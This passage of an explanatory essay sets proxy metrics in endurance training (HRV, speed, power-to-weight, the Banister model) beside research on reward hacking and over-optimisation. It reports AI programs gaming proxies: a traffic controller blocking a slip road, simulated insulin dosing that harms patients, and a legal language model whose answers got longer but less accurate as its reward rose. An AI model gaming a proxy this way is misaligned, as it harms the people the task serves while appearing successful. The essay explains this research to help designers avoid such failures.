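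Questionnaires separated the two states better. Bellenger and colleagues asked runners to compare their sleep, soreness, stress and other parts of daily life with what was normal for them. The average number of "worse than normal" answers rose from 1.3 to 7.3 after heavy training and fell to 2.2 after the taper. Fatigue alone was a less clear sign among the triathletes, because those who kept their power also felt more tired (their score rose from 4 to 9). Aubry and colleagues conclude that a coach should interpret heart rate recovery together with fatigue, performance and the phase of training.

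A designer might subtract a penalty for fatigue from the reward for heart rate recovery. In the overreached triathletes, average recovery improved by 7 beats from the starting point to the heavy phase, and average fatigue rose by 9 points. The heavy phase scores lower than the starting point only if the penalty for each point of fatigue is larger than the reward for about 0.78 beats of recovery. If the athletes reported only half of their extra fatigue, the penalty per point would have to exceed the reward for about 1.56 beats. The heart-rate term still rewards overreaching in both cases.

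### When the usual reading is right

Overreaching doesn't always raise HRV, which makes the ambiguity harder to handle. In *Monitoring fatigue state with heart rate‐based and subjective methods during intensified training*, Nuuttila, Uusitalo and colleagues (2024) followed 24 recreational runners through two weeks of much heavier training. Afterwards, twelve ran 3,000 metres an average of 2.5 per cent faster. The researchers classified eight others as overreached.

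Overnight heart rate rose by 3.2 per cent in the overreached runners and fell by 2.8 per cent in those who improved. Log-transformed HRV fell slightly in the overreached runners and rose in those who improved. Coaches usually read a rising heart rate and falling HRV as signs of poor adaptation to training, and here that reading would have been correct.

Nuuttila and colleagues recorded HRV during sleep, while Bellenger and colleagues recorded it after waking and after exercise. Most of the recreational runners also had one or two rest days a week, whereas the runners in the earlier experiment had none during the heavy phase. Either difference could matter. *Current and Future Trends in Strength and Conditioning for Female Athletes* summarises a study of 34 wrestlers from the Chinese national team, in which HRV far above or far below normal for more than two weeks was a sign of non-functional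 overreaching, the kind that brings no later gain. A reward that always treats higher HRV as better, or always as worse, would therefore be wrong for some of these athletes.

The recreational runners' self-reported readiness to train also fell further in the overreached group. The best test combined this rating with overnight heart rate and an index of running power relative to heart rate, and flagged a runner when at least two of the three passed their cut-offs. About 92 per cent of its flags were correct, and it identified every overreached runner. But the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same runners, so the test would probably be less accurate on new ones.

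Another candidate is the speed at which heart rate climbs when a run begins. *Optimisation of assessment of maximal rate of heart rate increase* (Nelson, Bellenger and colleagues, 2020) found that a faster climb was associated with a faster 5 km in 15 runners whose times first worsened and then improved. The relationship was significant in only 5 of the 16 combinations of running speed and recording length tested. At one speed, the climb became faster after heavy training, when the runners were slower. This measure may help researchers monitor athletes, but the evidence is too weak to use it as a reward.

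### Speed as a short-term measure

A designer might drop the heart-rate measures and reward performance alone, since peak power and 5 km speed would have ranked the phases of both experiments correctly. One difficulty is that performance tests are noisy. Bellenger and colleagues give the normal variation of their 5 km test as 1.3 per cent, or about 15 seconds for a runner who takes 19:35. The difference between two tests varies more, because both contain error, and has a standard deviation of about 22 seconds. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a runner whose fitness hasn't changed will be at least 22 seconds slower in the second test about 15 per cent of the time, and a 22-second slowdown is as large as the average in the experiment.

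Averaging many tests would reduce the noise, but an all-out 5 km is itself hard training. Aubry and colleagues note that coaches and athletes dislike repeated performance tests because they disrupt the training plan. Heart-rate measures are appealing in large part because a watch can collect them during an easy run or overnight, without disrupting training.

The timing of a test can also hide a decline. Nuuttila and colleagues give the example of a runner who improves by 1.5 per cent in the first nine days of heavy training and then gets 1 per cent slower over the next five. Tests on only the first and last days would show a net gain of about half a per cent, even though she was getting slower by the end. A training program based on those results could then prescribe another two weeks of the same training.

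A measure can also get worse before the athlete improves. In a pilot study by Bell, Ruddock and colleagues (2025), *Effects of a 5-Day Back Squat Overreaching Protocol on Strength Performance*, eight trained men did heavy squats on five consecutive days. Their jump height fell during those days and took up to a week to return to normal. Their maximum squat was 4.8 per cent above its starting value after one week of tapering and 5.2 per cent above it after two. A program rewarded for jump height on the fifth day would learn to avoid this training, while one rewarded for maximum squat two weeks later would learn to repeat it. The study had no control group, so we don't know how much the men would have gained from ordinary training.

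Even a correctly timed speed test can show a gain without detecting harm to the athlete's health. Nuuttila and colleagues cite research linking functional overreaching to stiffer arteries, poorer glucose tolerance and more respiratory infections. These problems would lower a reward for speed only if they also slowed the athlete on the day of the test. The performance gain may also be smaller than it could have been. Aubry and colleagues cite their earlier finding that overreached triathletes improved less after a taper than athletes who did the same heavy training and became tired without losing performance.

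### Power-to-weight and under-eating

On a steep climb, a cyclist's speed depends mostly on her power divided by her body weight. A program rewarded for this ratio can raise it by making her stronger or by making her lighter. Suppose she produces 300 watts and weighs 70 kg, or 4.29 watts per kilogram. If she then eats too little for some weeks, loses 4 kg and drops to 290 watts, the ratio rises to 4.39. It rises whenever she loses a smaller percentage of her power than of her weight.

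Unlike the overreached runners, this rider may really be faster for a while, at least uphill. Speed and the reward agree, and it is her health that suffers. The International Olympic Committee's 2023 consensus statement describes the condition she risks as *relative energy deficiency in sport*, or REDs. It is a syndrome of impaired physical and psychological functioning that can affect both women and men when the energy left for the body after training is too low for too long. Sports scientists call this remainder energy availability:

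energy availability = (energy eaten − energy used in exercise) / fat-free body mass

A rider with 50 kg of fat-free mass who eats 2,400 kilocalories and uses 900 in training has 30 kilocalories per kilogram left for everything else her body does. A long deficit can disturb hormones and menstrual cycles, weaken bones, cause frequent illness and eventually worsen performance. These effects can take months to become obvious, and a power meter and scales would not detect most of them.

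Adding HRV to the reward as a health check might make matters worse. Nuuttila and colleagues note that earlier research has linked both calorie restriction and relative energy deficiency to higher parasympathetic activity, which usually means higher HRV. An underfed rider could therefore score well on both power-to-weight and "recovery". They also suggest that under-eating could explain some of the conflicting results from heavy training. In their experiment, they told the runners roughly how much more energy they would need and weighed them before each test. Body weight stayed stable, and HRV did not rise in the overreached group. This fits the suggestion but doesn't test it, because no group ate too little.

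### Letting HRV decide when to go easy

Coaches can use heart rate variability (HRV) without trying to maximise it. In *HRV-guided training*, the athlete first measures her HRV every day for several weeks to find her normal range, often within half a standard deviation of her average. She then does each planned hard session if her recent HRV is normal, and replaces it with easy running or rest if it is too low. HRV only determines when she trains hard, and her coach still judges the plan by how fast she can run.

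Some versions of the rule permit hard training when HRV is above the range, so they would have prescribed more intervals to an overreached runner whose HRV had risen. Others treat readings on either side of the range as a warning, which removes any advantage in pushing HRV ever higher.

Schaffarczyk and Sperlich (2026) warn in *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* that an HRV range computed from recent weeks can drift and change the thresholds unintentionally. If HRV climbs slowly during weeks of overload, the program may come to treat the high readings as normal. The workload ratio's moving baseline causes a similar problem.

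The evidence that training guided by heart rate variability (HRV) works better than fixed plans is weak. *Heart Rate Variability-Guided Training for Enhancing Cardiac-Vagal Modulation* (Manresa-Rocamora, Sarabia and colleagues, 2021) pooled eight trials, none longer than eight weeks, with 199 participants in total. It reports group differences in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring HRV-guided training.

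| Outcome | Difference | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance performance | 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Maximal oxygen uptake | 0.13 | −0.12 to 0.39 |
| HRV (RMSSD or a closely related index) | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |

The clearest gain was in HRV, the measure that guided the training. The gain in performance was less than half as large and could be zero. A small trial in people with heart disease, *Heart Rate Variability-Guided Training for Improving Mortality Predictors*, had a similar result. Weekly HRV improved more in the patients whose training followed it, but maximal oxygen uptake and the other outcomes did not. The larger gain in HRV is to be expected, since a rule that prescribes rest whenever HRV falls should help keep HRV up.

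*Monitoring and adapting endurance training on the basis of heart rate variability* (Düking, Zinner and colleagues, 2021) also pooled eight trials, probably including many of the same ones. It found almost no difference in performance (0.079) and a modest, statistically significant difference (0.296) in submaximal measures, such as the speed an athlete can hold before lactate accumulates. Schaffarczyk and Sperlich still relied on these two analyses for their pooled estimates in August 2026.

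A better argument for HRV-guided training is that it may protect people who do badly on a fixed plan. Manresa-Rocamora and colleagues describe a trial in which maximal oxygen uptake fell in one of nine runners on the HRV-guided plan and in four of eight on the fixed plan. In a trial with cyclists, one of seven got worse with HRV guidance, compared with three of eight without it. An average can hide such a difference, though with so few athletes it could easily be due to chance. Several of the HRV-guided groups also matched the results of the fixed plans with fewer hard sessions, which would be useful even without a gain in speed.

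Later trials have not settled the question. *Performance and physiological effects of race pace-based versus heart rate variability guided*, a 2025 trial, assigned 28 recreational runners to six-week plans based on HRV, heart rate or race pace, and found no significant difference in how much the groups improved. With only nine or ten runners per group, the trial could have missed a modest difference.

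The most encouraging result comes from a plan that used HRV as one signal among several. Nuuttila, Nummela and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized Endurance Training Based on Recovery and Training Status in Recreational Runners*, gave 14 runners a fixed plan and adjusted the training of 16 others twice a week. The adjustments depended on overnight HRV, reported fatigue and muscle soreness, and an index that compares a runner's speed with the speed her heart rate would predict:

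index = speed − (heart rate − standing heart rate) / k

Here k is the rise in heart rate, in beats per minute, for each extra km/h, which the researchers calculated from a treadmill test. The index is another form of speed per heartbeat, so it can also rise for the wrong reason, but the runners gained nothing by raising it. It counted against them only if it fell by more than 0.5 km/h, which corresponds to a heart rate three or four beats per minute higher at the same speed. HRV counted against them if it was outside their normal range. The researchers also kept the exact rule secret so nobody could manipulate the answers.

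After 12 weeks, the runners on the adjusted plan had cut their 10 km time by 6.2 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent on the fixed plan. Maximum treadmill speed rose by 4.0 per cent on the adjusted plan and 3.0 per cent on the fixed plan, a difference that could be due to chance. Only a tenth of the adjustments reduced the load, while about a third increased it, so the benefit may have come as much from finding runners who could do more as from resting those who were tired. The separate effect of HRV is unknown, because fatigue, soreness and the speed index were also used to make the adjustments.

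## Why maximising a proxy separates it from its goal

Heart rate, speed and training load are each misleading for reasons specific to the body. Even a measure without these flaws can mislead a program that picks the highest-scoring plan, because this favours plans whose scores are too high. The more plans the program compares, the more the highest score overstates the chosen plan's value.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

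Suppose a program compares 100 training plans, and each plan's score is its true value plus a random error. The values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring plan scores about 3.5 but has a true value of only about 1.8. Picking the highest score favours plans with large positive errors as well as plans with high true values. Because errors and values vary equally here, each contributes half of the winning score on average.

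Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With normal distributions and both means at zero, it is:

expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, the fraction is one fifth. The highest-scoring of 100 plans then has a score of about 5.6 and a true value of about 1.1.

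The program still gains by choosing this way, since a plan picked at random is worth 0 on average. A perfect measure would have found a plan worth about 2.5. With errors of this kind, a higher score always means a higher expected value. A designer who knows the variances can correct the exaggeration by shrinking every score, by half in the first example. Shrinking changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. A score based on one time trial should be shrunk more than a score based on ten.

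*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error doesn't change how options rank. For example, a watch that adds 0.2 km/h to every reading does no harm, because it still ranks the plans correctly.

Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. In another invented example, the watch is exactly right for 99 plans in 100. For the remaining one, it loses its satellite signal and adds between 10 and 1,000 to the score.

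| Plans compared | Best score with normal errors | True value of that plan | True value of the plan chosen with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | About 0 |

When the program chooses among ten plans, usually none has a faulty score, and the program does well. With 1,000 plans, about ten have faulty scores, and the program picks the one with the largest error. Because that error is unrelated to how good the plan is, the runner ends up no better off than with a plan chosen at random.

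*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as x grows. Suppose the error is independent of the true value, and the program keeps raising the minimum score it accepts. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all the options. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options keeps rising.

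Maximising a proxy can leave the goal worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the measure's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the effect benign if more optimisation keeps helping, weak if it becomes useless, and strong if it does harm.

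Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, though Kwa and colleagues accept that this seems false in practice. It was false for the overreached triathletes, whose heart rate recovery overstated their condition most when their power was lowest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without this assumption.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, but this isn't evidence about the errors in GPS watches. A designer can guard against the largest errors by limiting the reward, for example by discarding any kilometre faster than the world record.

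### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, including luck in a noisy test. The definitions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from training |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, and selection favours the difference | The plan with the fastest time trial was partly the one tested on a windless day |
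| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Runners who cover 60 km a week race faster than those who cover 30, so a program prescribes 300 |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other | Norwegian youth teams managed their workload ratios, with no clear drop in health problems |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the proxy | A runner lends her watch to a faster teammate |

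The adversarial variant covers gaming. The other three can occur when everyone is honest and every sensor works.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A designer can estimate the noise in a time trial from ordinary data and allow for it. But ordinary data include nobody who runs 300 km a week, so they don't show what happens at that volume.

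### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

In 2022, theorists asked whether a designer could rule out reward hacking by choosing the proxy carefully. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let the *true reward* be one that captures the intended outcome exactly. The true reward and the proxy are *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

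J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, never reverses the owner's ranking of any two sets of cleaned rooms. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner gets 1 point instead of 2. A reward can therefore leave something out safely, but only if everything it leaves out matters little enough in total.

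Their main theorem concerns programs with much more freedom than this robot. If the available policies include an *open set*, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must rank all the policies identically. An open set means, roughly, that the program can adjust each of its action probabilities a little in any direction, for instance by prescribing intervals on 31 per cent of mornings instead of 30. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same from it.

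The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum. The sum counts how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted, and weights each count by the reward for that action in that state. The expected returns for the proxy and the goal are therefore sums of the same counts with different weights. If the weights differ in any way that affects the ranking of programs, some small change in the counts raises one sum and lowers the other, and a program with enough freedom can make that change.

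Suppose a runner's true reward counts speed and subtracts a little for injury risk, while the proxy counts only speed. Unless speed and safety rank policies the same way, some policy will score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Restricting the program to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not prevent this, because those policies also contain an open set.

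The theorem assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that every state can be reached, and that the reward depends only on what happens at each step. It makes no assumption about how the body responds to training. The theorem does not apply if the program can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as six fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in that proof. The result fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, an unusual case that is easy to exclude. Even when the result holds, the proxy a coach already has may not be unhackable.

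*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument from wrong rewards to wrong models. If a program has enough freedom and plans with an inaccurate model of how the athlete responds, the model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the reward is perfect. In this case, limiting the program to a finite list of policies does not guarantee an exception.

A proxy counts as hackable even if the reversal slows the runner by only a hundredth of a second, or if no learning program would ever come across the two policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". But their theorem means that the formula for a program's reward is not enough on its own to prove the program safe.

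### Why the true reward often rises first

Designers may trust a bad proxy because it works at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's visit counts. The possible points fill a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which its return rises fastest. Learning moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side.

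Suppose a training plan for a tired runner has only two variables, the weekly hours of hard and easy training, which can total at most ten. Each hard hour adds 3 points to the proxy and each easy hour adds 2, while the true benefit to the runner is 1 point for a hard hour and 2 for an easy one. A program that starts from zero hours and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest adds three hard hours for every two easy ones.

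The program reaches the limit at six hard hours and four easy ones. The proxy is 26 and the true benefit is 14, and both have risen up to this point. After this, the proxy can rise only if hard hours replace easy ones. Each swap adds a point to the proxy and takes a point from the true benefit. The program ends with ten hard hours, a proxy of 30 and a true benefit of 10.

The two directions in this example are about 30 degrees apart. A smaller angle makes the true reward less likely to fall. The program must turn each time it reaches a new side, and after each turn the true reward may start to fall.

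The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn, and Karwowski and colleagues use this warning sign to derive a rule for stopping. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, learning should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the running example, the proxy gains about 3.6 points per unit of distance at first and 0.7 along the limit. The threshold is about 1.8, so the program stops at the limit, where the true benefit is 14.

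The idea was tested on many small artificial problems, such as finding a route across a grid. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the problem. The rule also requires the designer to know how far the proxy is from the true reward, which is hard when the true reward includes an athlete's health in ten years.

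### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with the goal in the past. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this correlation. A reward counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions produced by a *base policy*, such as the way a coach already trains her athletes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

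Under this definition, a trivial reversal alone does not make a proxy hackable. The definition also excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as paying a runner to be slow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

The definition leads to a lower limit on how the true reward can change. If r is the correlation under the base policy, then

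change in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both changes are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. It is zero if the mix is the same, and it grows very quickly when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely did. The formula does not cover a policy that does something the base policy never did.

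A high correlation between proxy and true value is not enough on its own. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows this with a small example of three possible answers from a language model. The same numbers can also describe three training plans that a coach uses 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time. Across her choices, the correlation is 0.88, which most sports scientists would consider very good. The last two columns apply the formula to a program that always chooses the same plan.

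| Plan | Coach's use | Proxy | True value | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 | At least +0.55 | +1.00 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 | No worse than −1.72 | −0.91 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 | No worse than −2.39 | −2.19 |

A program that maximises the proxy will always choose plan C, the worst of the three. The coach used plan C so rarely that it barely affected the correlation, and the formula penalises it heavily for the same reason (its χ² is 49, compared with about 1 for plan A). A program that maximised the guaranteed change instead would choose plan A.

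The formula cannot always guarantee an improvement over the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the formula cannot identify one. The formula can still prevent harm in those cases, because the program can keep to the base policy.

### The simulated glucose experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings. One was a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, based on a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. In this setting, a program monitors a patient's blood glucose and decides how much insulin to give. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin.

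| How the program chose doses | True reward (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unfamiliar actions | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unfamiliar states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Each row for a trained program gives the median of five runs at the best penalty strength the researchers tried. Training on the proxy alone made the health score more than eight times as bad as under the base policy, even though the two rewards were correlated under that policy.

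The first penalty depends only on how closely each dose resembles the one the base policy would have given in the same situation. A program can satisfy it by giving slightly less insulin every time, and the small reductions add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range, much as the runner's load grew elevenfold while her workload ratio stayed under its cap. The second penalty also applies when the glucose level becomes unusual. A program trained with it closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a program trained on the true reward.

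The glucose task comes from experiments that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2022. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan's team wrote proxy rewards by hand for several simulated environments and found reward hacking in five of nine cases. More capable programs often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true one. In some environments the true reward fell suddenly once programs passed a certain level of capability, so tests on a weaker program would not have revealed the problem.

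In another task from that set, which Laidlaw and colleagues repeated, a program controlled a few of the cars on a simulated motorway. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was shorter journeys for everyone. Under normal driving, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. The program learned to block the slip road, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast but left the cars on the slip road waiting indefinitely.

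### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. Gao and colleagues studied what happens as this training continues. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges, then trained smaller reward models on its outputs to serve as proxies.

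They optimised each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, much as the program picked one of 100 plans. The alternative was reinforcement learning. They measured how far the result had moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outcomes. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

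best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the true reward rises and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

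The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions then fit the results up to 60,000. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional error, and most of the decline, which the β term describes, to extremal error. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

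Larger proxies and more training data gave a higher peak and less decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing useful. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, which seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings on capability. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, while Pan and colleagues also varied training time and how finely the programs could control their actions.

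Later work has confirmed the first part of the curve and explained how it depends on data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. In their experiments the data term of this formula explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak true reward across different amounts of data. They used up to 300,000 comparisons and a much larger judge than Gao and colleagues had.

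Because of the logarithm, the limit on the gain rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent. The formula also suggests that K should grow in line with log M, and that optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, this means roughly that a designer should not choose among many more options than she has comparisons. The same formula may not hold for athletes, but a program with two years of one runner's records probably has too little data to search a million plans.

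*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward could rise and then fall as the proxy was optimised, but could also rise throughout, fall from the beginning, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an early decline in a language model trained for legal reasoning. Its figures cover the first tenth of training, and the researchers measured accuracy on 84 questions they had kept out of training.

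| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 0.002 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 0.007 |

Each figure is uncertain by several percentage points because the test had only 84 questions, but a later test on 320 questions found a much larger loss. By the end of training, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong, and only four from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The early decline happened while the KL divergence was still tiny, so a small average change in behaviour did not prevent it.

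### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Maximising a proxy without limit is safe if the proxy ranks every policy correctly, but designers seldom have such a proxy for health. With an imperfect proxy, safety depends on how hard the program optimises, how large the proxy's errors can be and how far the program moves from familiar behaviour.

Weak optimisation often helps even when strong optimisation would do harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this in a theoretical model. A sufficiently capable program that maximises a proxy containing limited information about the goal does worse than one with no information, but a program with sufficiently limited capability can do better than the status quo. A coach who uses a noisy speed test to choose among five sensible plans is unlikely to pick a disastrous one. The results still need checking, since the legal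 model's accuracy was already falling early in training.

If the proxy's estimate of every policy is within c of the true value, the policy with the highest proxy score is at most 2c worse than the best one available, because the proxy can underrate the best policy by at most c and overrate the chosen one by at most c. A runner whose training plan is chosen using a speed test that is never wrong by more than 1 per cent would therefore be at most about 2 per cent slower than she would be on the best plan. This guarantee covers only speed. If the designer also wants her to be healthy, the proxy's error includes every harm that the test fails to detect. Capping the reward removes absurd readings from a faulty watch, but it does not limit the error from undetected harm.

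The most practical condition is to stay close to the behaviour on which the correlation was measured, and the glucose results show that this includes the athlete's state as well as her sessions. For a runner, this means comparing her accumulated load, sleep and fatigue, as well as the length of today's run, with those in the records. The records also have to contain the outcome that matters. If a coach has logged every runner's speed for ten years but none of their injuries, she cannot calculate how closely speed has correlated with health, so she has no value of r to use in the formula from Laidlaw and colleagues.

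## What happens when a fitness–fatigue model is optimised

A program can prescribe harmful training even when its designers have chosen the right goal. Suppose they reward race-day performance itself and supply an equation that predicts it from training. The program can then evaluate millions of plans without testing any on an athlete. It will pick the plan with the highest predicted performance, even if the equation is inaccurate for that plan.

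In 1975, Eric Banister, who also devised the TRIMP score, and his colleagues published an equation of this kind, which became the *fitness–fatigue model*. *The Use of Fitness-Fatigue Models for Sport Performance Modelling* (Imbach, Sutton-Charani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's structure lets researchers calculate an optimal sequence of training doses, but that its record at describing and predicting performance is mixed. *Modelling the effect of training on performance in road cycling* (Scarf, Shrahili and colleagues, 2019) notes that commercial software already uses such models to plan training.

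### The Banister model

In the model, every session has two effects, a gain in fitness that fades slowly and fatigue that fades quickly. Performance on day n is a baseline plus the fitness left over from all earlier sessions, minus the fatigue left over from them:

P(n) = P₀ + Σ w(i) × [k₁e^(−(n−i)/τ₁) − k₂e^(−(n−i)/τ₂)]

The sum covers every day i before day n, and w(i) is the training load on day i. The values below are averages from a study in which eight people trained on exercise bikes for fourteen weeks.

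| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Performance before training | 104.8 units |
| k₁ | Fitness gained per unit of load | 0.048 |
| k₂ | Fatigue caused per unit of load | 0.117 |
| τ₁ | Days for fitness to fade to 37 per cent of its initial size | 38 |
| τ₂ | Days for fatigue to fade to 37 per cent of its initial size | 1.9 |

A session does harm at first, because k₂ is larger than k₁. It pays off once the remaining fatigue is smaller than the remaining fitness. The break-even time t is the point at which the two are equal:

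k₁e^(−t/τ₁) = k₂e^(−t/τ₂)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

t = τ₁τ₂ / (τ₁ − τ₂) × ln(k₂/k₁)

With the values in the table, this is 2.0 × 0.891, or 1.78 days. A session the day before a race therefore slows the athlete down, while a session two days before helps slightly. The benefit peaks 7.77 days after the session.

### The plan with the highest predicted performance

Ceddia, Bondell and Taylor (2025), in *Mathematical Modelling and Optimisation of Athletic Performance*, looked for the sequence of daily loads that maximises P(n) on a chosen day. Without further restrictions, the problem has no solution, because any session before the break-even point adds to performance on that day in proportion to its load, so increasing the load can raise performance without limit.

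They therefore added a constraint for every day:

0 ≤ k₂w(i) ≤ P(i)

The left side rules out negative training. The right side caps the fatigue from a session at the athlete's performance that day, since nobody can lose more performance than they have. Ceddia and colleagues accept that real athletes should stop well before this limit, but they wanted a limit that followed from the model without extra assumptions about injury.

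Their Theorem 1 shows that whenever k₁ is smaller than k₂ and fatigue fades faster than fitness, the best plan is to train to the limit every day until the break-even time before the race, then rest completely. The revised version of the paper proves this result, which the first version had conjectured from simulations.

For a race on day 5, the optimal plan is short enough to work out by hand. The athlete trains to the limit on days 1 to 3 and rests on day 4.

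| Day | Predicted performance | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.8 | 896 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 724 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 793 |
| 4 | 108.6 | 0 |
| 5 (race) | 149.1 | – |

The limit on day 1 is 104.8 / 0.117, or about 896 units. By day 2, that session has left 41.9 units of fitness and 61.9 of fatigue, so performance is 104.8 + 41.9 − 61.9 = 84.8, which sets the limit for the next session. By race day, the three sessions add 25.9, 14.7 and 3.7 units to her predicted performance. If the athlete also trained to the limit on day 4, the prediction would be only 128.4.

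The optimised plan raises predicted performance by 44 units in four days. The eight people in the study improved by 33.3 units in fourteen weeks, from 104.8 to 138.1. After four weeks of the plan, predicted performance reaches 6,125 units, about 58 times the starting level. After fourteen weeks, it has risen by about 416 million units.

The predictions explode because a fitter athlete has a higher limit, and the larger sessions it permits make her fitter still. Ceddia and colleagues show that performance levels off only if

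k₂ × (1 + 1/(e^(1/τ₂) − 1)) > k₁ / (e^(1/τ₁) − 1)

With the fitted values, the left side is 0.29 and the right side is 1.80, so performance grows without end, eventually by about 17 per cent a day. A stricter limit slows this growth but may not stop it. If a session could reduce the day's performance by at most a tenth, performance could still grow by about 0.9 per cent a day forever under the same equation.

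### Why rest in the middle does not help

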